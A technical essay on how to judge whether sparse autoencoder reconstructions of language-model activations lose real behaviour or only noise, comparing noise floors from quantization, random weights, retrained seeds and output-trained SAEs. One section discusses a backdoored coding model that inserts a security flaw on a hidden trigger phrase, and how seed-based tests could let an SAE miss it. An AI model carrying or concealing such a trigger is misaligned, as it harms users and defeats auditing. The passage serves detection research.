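Compressing a language model can change many of its outputs while barely changing its average score, because the changes cancel out. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. On a set of school maths problems, one large model scored 69.5% both before and after 8-bit quantization, but 12.4% of its answers had flipped. About 6% of the answers must have become right and another 6% wrong. In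 a similar comparison for Llama 2 13B, the changes in individual tokens' log-probabilities were roughly symmetric around zero, so the average likelihood barely changed.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates the answers a quantized model gains from those it loses. SAE evaluations could likewise separate the nats gained on correct tokens from the nats lost. This still wouldn't identify accidental preferences, which also produce gains and losses, or the swap of Sydney for Melbourne, which produces neither. If the correct token's average probability falls, that is good evidence that the reconstruction has damaged something useful, but if it doesn't fall, the shift could still be more than noise.

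### Putting random noise in place of the unexplained part

Another test comes from work on compact proofs, which are guarantees about a model's performance that take much less computation than running the model on every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines a proof as a sound computation of the worst-case error, and the proof's length as the amount of compute it takes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers turn an explanation into a program, called a verifier, that uses the explanation and the model's weights to compute a worst-case bound on performance. A good explanation makes the bound tighter or reduces the compute the verifier needs.

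The 2024 experiments used 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. If each list has four numbers and each number has 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million lists, and the obvious proof is to run the model on all of them. An explanation of how the model finds the maximum lets the verifier check far fewer cases, but the verifier also has to bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

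This is difficult even if the remainder is harmless. Suppose it has 100 terms, each of which can change a logit by up to 0.01. A proof must allow for all of them changing the logit in the same direction, for a total of 1. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be only $0.01 \times \sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. *Compact Proofs* identifies the compounding of such structureless noise as a key obstacle to proving good bounds.

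In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested replacing the supposed noise with real random noise and checking whether performance survived. One of the researchers replied that this was essentially causal scrubbing, except that causal scrubbing takes its replacements from other inputs. In the researchers' own model, the noise was about four standard deviations worse than random, so it seemed to have some structure. The researcher thought this was probably because random lists usually have a large maximum, so accuracy on lists with small maximums mattered less in training. Very preliminary results on another toy task suggested that few explanations leave out only noise and are still hard to prove.

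For an SAE, the unexplained part is the reconstruction error $e$. The test would keep $\hat{x}$, add the error from a randomly chosen position in another text, and compare the loss with the original model's. If the loss didn't rise, the error on each particular input would count as noise. Ordinary substitution instead sets the error to zero, which may raise the loss just because later layers normally receive activations with an error of the usual size. The same-distance perturbations in the previous section start from the original activation, so they keep everything in $e$.

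The test can misclassify an SAE's own errors as behaviour. If the SAE sets a feature's strength 0.5 too high on one input, the reconstruction error includes a correction of −0.5 along that feature. Replacing that error with another input's error removes the correction, so the loss may rise even if the SAE has found every feature the model uses.

The test can also misclassify behaviour as noise. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 after "the engineer said that", while real texts are evenly split. The expected loss is 0.78 nats. If random noise instead gives "he" a probability of 0.7 in half of the texts and "she" 0.7 in the other half, the expected loss is the same. The test would therefore classify a consistent gender bias as noise, even though anyone checking the model for bias would want to know about it.

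The same commenter proposed a variant in which developers add noise of a known size to the activations throughout training and use. Any mechanism the model learned would have to work above this noise floor, so researchers could safely ignore anything below it. The variant can't help with models that are already trained.

### Controls with random weights

Redwood used an untrained model as an example of something with no interesting behaviour to explain. Researchers can also use a model with random weights as a control, by running their method on it and discounting any finding that is just as strong there.

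Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of brain regions tested, found regions that apparently responded to the emotions shown. Méloux and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from a randomised language model's activations with better than chance accuracy. Testing against random networks removed some false discoveries, but they call passing such a test "a very low bar".

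In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active features on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on small models.

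SAEs on random networks mostly learned features that responded to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues think random networks may preserve, or even amplify, sparse structure already in the text. If so, the SAEs could be describing something real but very simple.

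A random-network control is more useful for studying features than output shifts. Heap and colleagues point out that loss recovered is meaningless for a random network, because its loss is terrible with or without the SAE. KL divergence doesn't help much either. The network's outputs are nearly uniform whatever its activations are, so even a bad reconstruction would cause little divergence.

The control could also lead researchers to discard genuine behaviour. A feature that responds only to the word "not" would probably appear in an SAE for a random network, because the same word always enters the network as the same vector. Finding the feature in both the random and trained networks shows only that training wasn't needed to produce it, and the trained model might still use it to reverse the meaning of a sentence.

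Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and in a "frozen encoder" SAE the same is true of the weights that determine when each feature fires. A "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but every direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features, the average scores over three training runs were:

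| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting concepts | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Detecting concepts means predicting a property of a text, such as its sentiment, from a single feature. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing facts means changing one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. Explained variance separated the fully trained SAEs from the controls in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and SAE types, while the other two measures did so in about two thirds of them.

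The CE increase and KL divergence distinguished trained SAEs from the controls less clearly. The fully frozen controls did modestly worse than trained SAEs on both, and the soft-frozen ones matched or sometimes beat fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU type. So an SAE can come close to preserving the output distribution even when training has only partly determined its feature directions.

However, the soft-frozen SAE is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction that training prefers. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.31, explained variance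 fell to 0.69 but the editing score was still 0.68. This is stronger evidence than the result at 0.8 that the editing score doesn't depend on having found the right features.

### Interpreting a model at a chosen precision

In *Dmitry's Koan* (2025), the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob argues that people only ever interpret a network at some level of precision and should say which level they mean. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a single boundary between behaviour and noise.

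Vaintrob's example of too little precision is an n-gram model, which predicts the next token from counts of what followed the last few. Using sequences of up to three or four tokens, it achieves most of the fall in loss between an untrained transformer and a large Llama model. With invented numbers, if the loss were 10.8 nats for the untrained model, 4.5 for the n-gram model and 2 for the Llama model, the n-gram model would recover 72% of the loss. Nobody would accept a table of token counts as an explanation of Llama, and Vaintrob notes that even GPT-1 predicts text better.

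At the other extreme, an explanation would have to cover every accident of training. Vaintrob lists four sources of noise that a realistic explanation must allow for:

- the data contain accidents that no model could predict, such as a writer's passing distractions;
- the training set is a finite sample, so it never fully determines the distribution behind it;
- training depends on arbitrary choices, including the starting weights and the order of the examples;
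- the network may only be able to approximate the function it has learned, as when ReLU units fit a smooth curve with straight segments.

Explaining everything that lowers the loss might avoid the need to choose a precision, but it would include memorised training examples, each of which lowers the training loss slightly. Measuring loss on new text excludes most of these, but not all. If fans of an obscure novel have posted the same quotation dozens of times, it will probably appear in both the training and the test data, so memorising it lowers the test loss too. Vaintrob doubts that a useful explanation of a language model needs to include that quotation.

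He suggests defining a model's "natural scale" as its loss minus the loss of a much better model, which stands in for perfect prediction. If a model had a loss of 2.5 nats and the best available model 2.0, the scale would be 0.5 nats. If used directly as a limit on the CE increase, 0.5 nats would be very lenient, since none of the SAEs that Delisle and Tan measured raised the loss by more than 0.24 nats. The limit would also loosen whenever someone released a better model, even if the SAE and the model under study stayed the same.

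Vaintrob mainly uses the scale to decide how far to degrade a model before checking which behaviours remain. His method, "natural degradation", has three steps.

1. Choose a loss somewhat higher than the model's own.
2. Starting from the trained weights, alternate steps that lower the loss with random steps, so that the weights wander among nearby settings with roughly the chosen loss.
3. Run the interpretability experiment on the resulting models.

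Behaviours that need many precise weights but barely affect the loss should disappear first. Suppose a memorised quotation depends on 20 weights, each with an even chance of staying close enough to its trained value. Only about one in a million random settings of the weights would keep the quotation. A more general behaviour would survive more often, because settings without it would usually have too high a loss. Vaintrob prefers this method to using earlier checkpoints from training, because models often learn less general behaviours before more general ones.

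If an SAE raises the loss by 0.1 nats, researchers could compare the model running on the SAE's reconstructions with versions of the model degraded by the same amount. If the degraded versions still predicted Sydney as the capital of Australia but the model with the reconstructions predicted Melbourne, the SAE would have lost something that a 0.1-nat increase in loss typically leaves intact, which couldn't be detected by measuring effective compute.

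But the method ranks behaviours by their value for predicting text, which is not always why people care about them. The refusal in the earlier example, which matters at one position in 10,000, would contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so degradation could remove it early. Developers also often teach refusals by fine-tuning, which makes the problem harder because it changes the loss in unpredictable ways. Vaintrob acknowledges this difficulty and says it isn't obvious that loss is a good measure of precision. *Dmitry's Koan* proposes several experiments but reports no results.

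### Differences between copies of a model

If noise comes partly from arbitrary choices in training, researchers could measure it by training the same model from several random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They would then calculate the KL divergence between the copies' output distributions. If a reconstruction shifted the model's output distribution by less than this, the shift would count as noise.

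The copies already exist for some small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) released 45 new training runs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, making ten runs of each size including the originals. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five runs of each size on 4,662 tokens of text. The copies' predictions first became more alike, as all of them learned how common each word is. The predictions then became less alike as the models began to use context, even though every copy was getting better at predicting text. The larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again, but those of the smallest models were about as different at the end of training as at the start.

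Copies agreed well about common words and grammatical words such as "the", and poorly about rare words, nouns and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning. Fehlauer and colleagues list example tokens with divergences from 0.01 to 2.9, so an average is a poor guide to the divergence at any one position.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence from the probabilities that models give to 10,000 whole texts. Their unit is bits per byte of text:

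| Comparison | Typical KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M from different seeds | 0.1 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantization | 0.49 |

The quantization results come from 50 popular models and the seed result from one small one, so these figures don't show that quantization changes a model more than retraining does. The figures also aren't directly comparable with SAE results in nats per token, because Kishino and colleagues estimated them from variation across whole texts. They left out two Pythia runs whose loss had spiked during training, and including such runs could raise the noise floor.

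Compression is a poor substitute for retraining when setting the noise floor, although it takes much less compute. Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization shifted related models in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.98 within three model families, so the changes were systematic. The flipped maths answers also suggest that some of these changes matter to users.

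Rerunning the same model gives a stricter noise floor. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting a model, changing its software or processing inputs in different batches. Those differences come from how the computation is run, so few people would ask an SAE to explain them. Most of the variation that Redwood wanted to ignore would still count under this test, because it is the same on every run.

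The following invented figures show how the choice of floor could affect the result for an SAE. All are average KL divergences from the original model, in nats per token:

| Next token | Share of positions | With the SAE | Another seed | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 70% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Rare word | 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| All positions | 100% | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

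Averaged over all positions, the SAE's shift is less than half the difference between seeds, so it would count as noise. It would count as behaviour if compression were the standard, because it is almost six times the shift from compression. On common words, however, the SAE changes the predictions 2.5 times as much as retraining does, so a separate noise floor for each kind of position would be better than one based on the average. The same is true of a floor based on compression, since *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that quantization changes the output most where the model is already uncertain.

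The full difference between seeds is also too generous a limit. Suppose each copy's log-probabilities are a shared prediction plus independent noise of equal size. The difference between two copies contains noise from both, so for small shifts the KL divergence between them is about twice the divergence between either copy and the shared prediction. An SAE that removed one copy's noise and nothing else would therefore shift that copy's output by about half the seed difference.

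Even if an SAE shifts the output distribution by the right amount, it might keep all the noise and lose something that every copy has learned. To check whether the preference for coffee over cocoa is noise, researchers could compare the log of the ratio of their probabilities in each copy. The original model's value is 0.92. If five retrained copies had values between 0.8 and 1.1, the preference would clearly be learned from the training data. If they had −0.7, 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.1, the preference would look like an accident. This test requires choosing a behaviour to check, but it depends much less on an arbitrary threshold.

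Retraining the SAE instead of the model takes less compute, but it only tests whether a feature depends on the SAE's seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different seeds. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group of unstable features appeared in almost none of the others. Removing unstable features affected the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their firing less often. But together the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, which suggests they weren't just noise. The SAEs apparently divided up the same structure in different ways, so a feature can depend on the seed and still describe something real in the model.

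### A quirk that only one copy has

The main objection to using seeds is that some accidents of training are important. Suppose a coding model inserts a security flaw only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. If this hidden trigger arose by chance in one training run, or someone added it to the finished model, the retrained copies won't have it. An auditor would want to find the trigger because nobody intended or expected it.

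The seed test would tend to pass an SAE that missed the trigger. Suppose that, at the position where the flaw begins, the original model gives the unsafe code a probability of 0.98 and every retrained copy gives it 0.01. The KL divergence between the original and a copy is then about 4.4 nats. An SAE that dropped the trigger would make the model behave like the copies, so its shift would also be about 4.4 nats, no more than the difference between seeds. A larger quirk would increase the difference between seeds, and with it the shift the test allows.

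This doesn't apply to every trigger. If the trigger came from poisoned training data, copies trained on the same data would probably learn it too, and the SAE's shift would stand out. But a trigger phrase is likely to be rare, and the results from Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that copies already differ most on rare tokens. A compressed copy might be a better comparison if compression left the trigger intact, because the copy would then match the original on the unsafe code, and the 4.4-nat shift would be far above the floor.

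Researchers could use retrained copies of the model to sort the changes an SAE causes, instead of dismissing the small ones. A change to behaviour that all the copies share probably means the SAE failed to capture something the model learned from its data. Changes to behaviour found only in the original might be harmless, but an auditor should look at the largest of these before calling them noise.

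## What changes when an autoencoder is trained to match the output

Almost all the SAEs described so far learned to match activations, and researchers checked the model's output only afterwards. In 2024, Braun and colleagues instead trained SAEs for GPT-2 small to match the model's output. Their results show how much of the usual output shift an SAE can avoid, and what the drawbacks are.

### Three training losses

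Squared error rewards an SAE for reproducing whatever varies most in the activations, even if later layers ignore it. Braun and colleagues suspected that SAEs were wasting many of their features this way. They compared the standard "local" loss with two alternatives, which in the notation used earlier are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} &= \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1, \\
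\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} &= D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1, \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{downstream}} &= D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + \lambda\lVert f(x)\rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\big\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\big\rVert_2^2.
\end{aligned}$$

For the output loss, they put the reconstruction into the frozen model at every training step and compared the new next-token distribution with the original. They then backpropagated through the later layers to update the SAE. This loss does not require $\hat{x}$ to be close to $x$. The downstream loss adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for changing the activations at later layers. The penalty compares $a^{(k)}$, the normal activation after layer $k$, with $\hat{a}^{(k)}$, the activation after substitution.

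Braun and colleagues chose three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2 small that did similar damage to its predictions:

| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use | CE increase (nats) | Length of reconstruction ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output only | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Output and downstream | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The output-only SAE needed 28 active features to do as well as the local SAE did with 69. With about 40 active features each, a local SAE increased CE by 0.23 nats, an output-only SAE by 0.10 and a downstream SAE by 0.12. A bigger dictionary or twice as much training data barely helped the local SAEs. More than half of their CE increase at this sparsity was therefore avoidable, so a CE increase from an ordinary SAE doesn't show that the model's behaviour is too complicated for a short list of features.

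The features also seemed no harder to understand. Braun and colleagues had language models describe about 200 features from each SAE and test the descriptions. Downstream SAEs scored about the same as local SAEs with similar numbers of active features, and higher in two of the three layers than local SAEs with similar CE increases.

Some of the saving apparently came from the downstream SAE drawing fewer fine distinctions. In one group of its features, each responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of texts, while the local SAE had separate features for "led by", "stop by", "killed by" and "Posted by". The difference between these uses seems to matter little for predicting the next word, though a reader might well want to know that GPT-2 separates them.

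### The same output by a different route

Matching the output constrains the activation only loosely, as the last column of the table shows. At positions after the first token of a text, the output-only SAE's reconstructions were on average less than a third as long as the activations they replaced. This does little harm to the output because GPT-2 rescales its activations. But later layers still add outputs of normal size to the residual stream, so shorter reconstructions give earlier computation less weight relative to later computation.

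At every later layer, activations were much further from the originals with the output-only SAE than with the local SAE. Rescaling all the activations to the same length narrowed the gap a lot, but the output-only SAE still did worst, so the difference was not only in length.

An SAE trained only to match the model's output can do so while giving a wrong explanation of how the model produces it. Suppose that GPT-2's sixth layer represents that a scene is set at breakfast, and that its ninth layer uses this to raise the probability of "coffee". An output-only SAE at the sixth layer could have a feature that raises the probability of "coffee" directly, since anything added to the residual stream can carry through to the end. The KL divergence might be zero, but a researcher reading the SAE's features would conclude that the model had already predicted "coffee" by the sixth layer, and would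 miss the later step that connects breakfast with coffee.

Matching the output alone does not seem to determine which features an SAE finds. Two output-only SAEs trained from different random seeds had nearly the same sparsity and CE increase, but their features were quite different. Local SAEs found similar features across seeds, and so did downstream SAEs. Many different sets of features can evidently produce GPT-2's output distribution, and at most a few of them could correspond to the features GPT-2 actually uses.

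The downstream penalty solved much of this problem with only a small loss of sparsity. In the later layers, the downstream SAE's errors were about as small as the local SAE's, although it had only about half as many active features. Stable features and similar activations don't prove that the mechanism is the same, but they rule out the most obvious shortcuts. In the coffee example, the SAE would be penalised for making "coffee" appear too early, in the seventh and eighth layers.

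### A direction the output hardly uses

In an appendix, Braun and colleagues describe a group of features that the downstream SAE could mostly leave out. The cluster, found near the end of GPT-2 small, contained 593 features from the local SAE and only two from the downstream SAE. They could find no common theme among the features, but all of them pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. That direction mainly separates the first token of a text, which has a very large activation, from the other tokens.

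The downstream SAE reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996, but at later positions the correlation was only 0.26. To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the component at every later position with its value from another text. The average KL divergence was 0.01 nats, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested. The local SAE had reproduced the component faithfully at every position, but it used hundreds of features that pointed partly away from the component to do so.

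This is the best concrete case for letting an SAE ignore something. The variation is real, and measures based on squared error weight it heavily, but replacing it with the variation from another text changes almost nothing. An SAE that leaves it out has a smaller dictionary and loses little that anyone could want explained.

This case is less clear than it looks, for two reasons. An average of 0.01 nats could still include a few large shifts. Braun and colleagues also set $\beta$ fifty times lower for this layer than for the middle one. A component missing from the residual stream is usually still missing one layer later, so a stronger downstream penalty might have made the SAE keep it.

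Training on the output is open to an objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues answer that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is reasonable as far as performance goes, but their own output-only SAE illustrates Goodhart's law. It got an excellent score through different computations from the original model's, and they added the downstream penalty to prevent this.

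The objection also affects how to interpret KL divergence scores. A low KL divergence is some evidence that a local SAE has captured what the model uses, because the SAE wasn't trained to match the output. The same score is much weaker evidence for an output-only SAE, so researchers need another test, such as checking the activations at later layers or the stability of the features.

### A short correction at the end of training

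Training on the output is slow because each step requires running the language model with and without the SAE, then backpropagating through the model. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, it took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) found that most of the benefit can be had with much less compute. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a small part of a typical training run. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap in cross-entropy between the original model and the model with the SAE.

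The two terms need balancing because squared error was between 50 and 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer. Karvonen rescaled the KL term on every batch to equal the squared error. On Gemma-2-2B, when the SAE had 40, 80 or 160 active features, the short fine-tune did at least as well as training with both terms throughout and took about half the time. With only 20 active features, the fine-tune did worse and was still improving when training stopped.

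He also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The model's loss on held-out text was virtually the same as with both terms, but the reconstructions were much further from the original activations, so dropping the reconstruction term had no benefit in this test.

Karvonen also tried placing a small extra network after the SAE, which gave about 60% of the fine-tune's improvement. But adding this network to an SAE he had already fine-tuned hardly improved it further. He concluded that the different methods were mostly correcting the same easily removed error, which training on squared error leaves behind.

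The most striking evidence for this is how small the correction can be. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + AB$, where $A$ has only $r$ columns and $B$ has only $r$ rows. For an SAE with 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B, updates with $r = 2$ captured more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE, though each had fewer than a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as the matrix it modified.

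An update this small could hardly add thousands of missing features, so this part of the CE increase probably came from errors in how the SAE used the features it had. This fits Engels and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs introduce some error of their own. Counting the whole CE increase as behaviour the SAE had failed to find would therefore overestimate what was missing. However, at least half of the gap remained after fine-tuning, and these experiments don't show what the rest consists of.

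A better match to the output did not reliably make the features better. Karvonen evaluated the fine-tuned SAEs on SAEBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier:

- Older SAEs with a ReLU encoder improved at detecting concepts with single features and at changing one fact about a city without changing others. They got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.
- TopK SAEs changed less, and nearly in the opposite way. They improved at removing misleading cues and got worse at editing facts.

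SAEs trained with the KL term throughout had similar cross-entropy scores but did notably worse on several of these tests. One possible reason is that output training has to process whole passages in order, whereas local training can shuffle activations from many texts. Karvonen compared batches of 2 and 32 passages during fine-tuning to see whether more variety helped, and found only minor differences. He also suggests that these SAEs may be closer to what the model computes, and that the benchmark may favour features people find tidy. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so a fall in a benchmark score is also hard to interpret.

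### Changing the model instead of the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted a finished SAE into a language model and froze the SAE. They then trained low-rank updates to the model's weights so that its output with the SAE in place would match the original model's output without it. On Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap.

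The method is especially effective when researchers insert several SAEs at once, as they would to trace a computation from layer to layer. With three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the model's loss from 3.55 nats to 2.45. With seven, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78. The losses before adaptation support Bushnaq's warning that several SAEs together could do far more damage than one.

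This method also trains on the output, so the adapted model might produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. Chen and colleagues checked this by comparing activations at the later layers with the original model's, and found them slightly closer after adaptation than before. Adapting only the layer immediately after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, which again suggests a simple correction.

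However, loss rose on 37% of tokens, and most of the average improvement came from small decreases on many others. We would expect this if the adapted layers had partly learned to guess. If the SAE drops the breakfast scene, later layers can't recover it from the features, but the adapted model could learn to favour coffee over cocoa because coffee is usually more likely. That would lower the average KL divergence even though the SAE still omitted the scene, and it would raise the loss on texts where cocoa was right.

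Chen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that interpretability usually tries to explain a given model, and this method changes the model. They argue that people who use SAEs are already working with an altered model, so they may as well use one that behaves more like the original. They also tested the adapted models without the SAE and found little change on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Gemma-2-2B went from 49.3% to 50.0% and Gemma-2-9B from 70.0% to 68.8%. As the quantization results showed, though, many of a model's answers can change while its score stays similar.

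Whether this matters depends on which model people will use. A hospital that relies on the original model learns about it only indirectly from an adapted copy. If the hospital ran the adapted model with the SAE permanently in place, the later layers would receive only what the SAE's features represent, so no information could be hidden in reconstruction error at that layer. The model would lose some performance, since the adapted Gemma-2-2B scored 45.8% on MMLU with its SAE inserted.

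Karvonen found that on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Researchers who want to study the original model seem to have little reason to change it.

### What people can still read from a reconstruction

Two SAEs with the same average KL divergence can also differ in what information researchers can find in their reconstructions. Researchers often look for information in activations with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries that predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is about medicine. If the later layers don't use that property on ordinary text, an SAE can drop it without increasing the KL divergence, but a probe trained on the reconstructions can then no longer detect it.

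In 2026, researchers proposed decoder-preserving SAEs to protect this kind of information. The "decoder" in the name is the probe, not the half of the SAE that rebuilds activations. Two SAEs can have equal squared error and equal sparsity while keeping different signals, so the method adds a term to the training loss that compares the best linear predictions from the original activations with the best ones from the reconstructions. The comparison covers many possible properties at once, and researchers can specify in advance which kinds matter most.

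On GPT-2 small, this training reduced the difference in predictions by about 11% in each of three paired runs, with the same squared error as the ordinary SAEs. It measurably changed what people could read from the reconstruction, but the average KL divergence on natural text passed a non-inferiority test, meaning that it was not worse than the ordinary SAEs' by more than a chosen margin.

The margin is a noise floor, and passing the test doesn't show whether rare behaviours are preserved. The benefit was also narrow. In one matched pair of SAEs for a Pythia model, probes that could use only a few features did no better with the new method. A reconstruction can preserve information even if no single feature represents it clearly.

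This matters for the hospital that wants to know whether its model uses a patient's ethnicity. The SAE might drop ethnicity even though it is present in the model, so a probe would fail to find it in the reconstruction. KL divergence won't reveal the omission if the model never uses ethnicity on the test texts. Preserving everything a probe could read would avoid that false reassurance, but it would fill the SAE with information the model might never use.

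### Reconstructions that predict better than the model

*ScopeSAE*, the source of the negative CE increase mentioned earlier, uses the output to select the activations the SAE learns from, but doesn't train on the output itself.

Ordinary SAEs work at one fixed layer. ScopeSAE picks a layer separately for every token, by computing a score for each layer $l$ from its activation $h_l$ and the probability of the next token $t$:

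$$s_l = h_l \cdot \nabla_{h_l} \ln p(t).$$

The score estimates how much the log-probability of $t$ would fall if zeros replaced the activation. The method chooses the layer with the highest score, trains a single TopK SAE on the chosen activations from all the tokens, and puts each reconstruction back where its activation came from. The main experiments use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with 64 active features:

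| SAE | CE increase (nats) | KL divergence as reported | Approximate KL per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, fixed layer | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |

The reported KL figures are far too large to be nats per token. They are probably totals for passages of 512 tokens, because *ScopeSAE*'s formula for its KL training loss divides by the number of passages. The last column is based on that assumption.

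ScopeSAE scores 103% on loss recovered, which means the model's loss is lower with the reconstructions than with the original activations. But ScopeSAE's KL divergence is about four and a half times that of the TopK SAE, so it moves the model's predictions much further from the originals. *ScopeSAE* presents this as a harmless consequence of improvement, since shifting probability towards the correct token necessarily changes the distribution.

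That is true, but it probably doesn't explain a shift this large. On the tokens where ScopeSAE helped, the log-probability of the correct token rose by about 0.44 nats on average. Raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.77 is a gain of about that size, and if the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.18 nats. If the per-token estimate is right, most of the shift probably came from something other than the correct token becoming more likely.

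ScopeSAE's reconstruction isn't faithful to the original model by either of the main standards. It doesn't preserve the output distribution, and it makes the loss lower than the original model's. The features may still be useful. *ScopeSAE* reports 5,319 interpretable features, against 2,916 for the TopK SAE, and strengthening or weakening selected features changed how helpful the model's answers were in the expected direction. These results are reasons to judge the features separately from the reconstruction's faithfulness.

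*ScopeSAE* attributes the gain to what the reconstruction leaves out, which is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient of the correct token's log-probability. Adding the perpendicular part of the error back raised the loss from 3.78 to 4.11 nats, while adding back the small part along the gradient lowered it to 3.67. The omitted part is therefore not irrelevant to prediction, and seems to interfere with it. A very small change perpendicular to the gradient has no effect on the log-probability, so the rise of 0.33 nats must come from changes too large for the gradient to describe.

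The table's last row comes from an experiment meant to identify what caused the improvement in loss. The researchers froze ScopeSAE's encoder and retrained only its decoder, with a KL term that pulled the output back towards the original model's. The KL divergence fell by four fifths and the improvement disappeared. They take this as evidence that the improvement depends on choosing activations by their relevance to the prediction.

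The experiment can't show what caused the gain. Any method that brings the output close enough to the original model's must also bring the loss back to the original level, so the gain would have shrunk whatever its cause. The experiment does show that the same encoder, with the same features active on every token, can support either a reconstruction that predicts the text better or one that reproduces the model better. Someone who wants to study the model should use the second, even though its loss recovered is lower.

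ScopeSAE doesn't need the actual next token to get this result. Its rule for choosing a layer uses that token, so the choice itself could leak the answer. But repeating the whole procedure with the model's own most likely token instead gave a CE increase of −0.206 nats, compared with −0.197 with the actual token. That difference is well within the variation between seeds.

Choosing the layer isn't enough either. When the researchers trained a separate ordinary SAE for each layer and switched between them using the same rule, CE increased by 0.08. The gain appeared only when a single SAE was trained on the selected activations.

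Even with the model's own guess, the rule uses information that ordinary substitution doesn't have, because the model must finish a complete run to produce the guess before the method decides which earlier layer to alter. The method also seems to reinforce the guess. When the model's top guess was right, ScopeSAE lowered the loss by 0.44 nats, or by 0.47 when the guess was used to choose the layer. When the top guess was wrong, the loss rose by 0.14 and 0.17 nats respectively. Only making the model more confident in its first choice would produce the same pattern.

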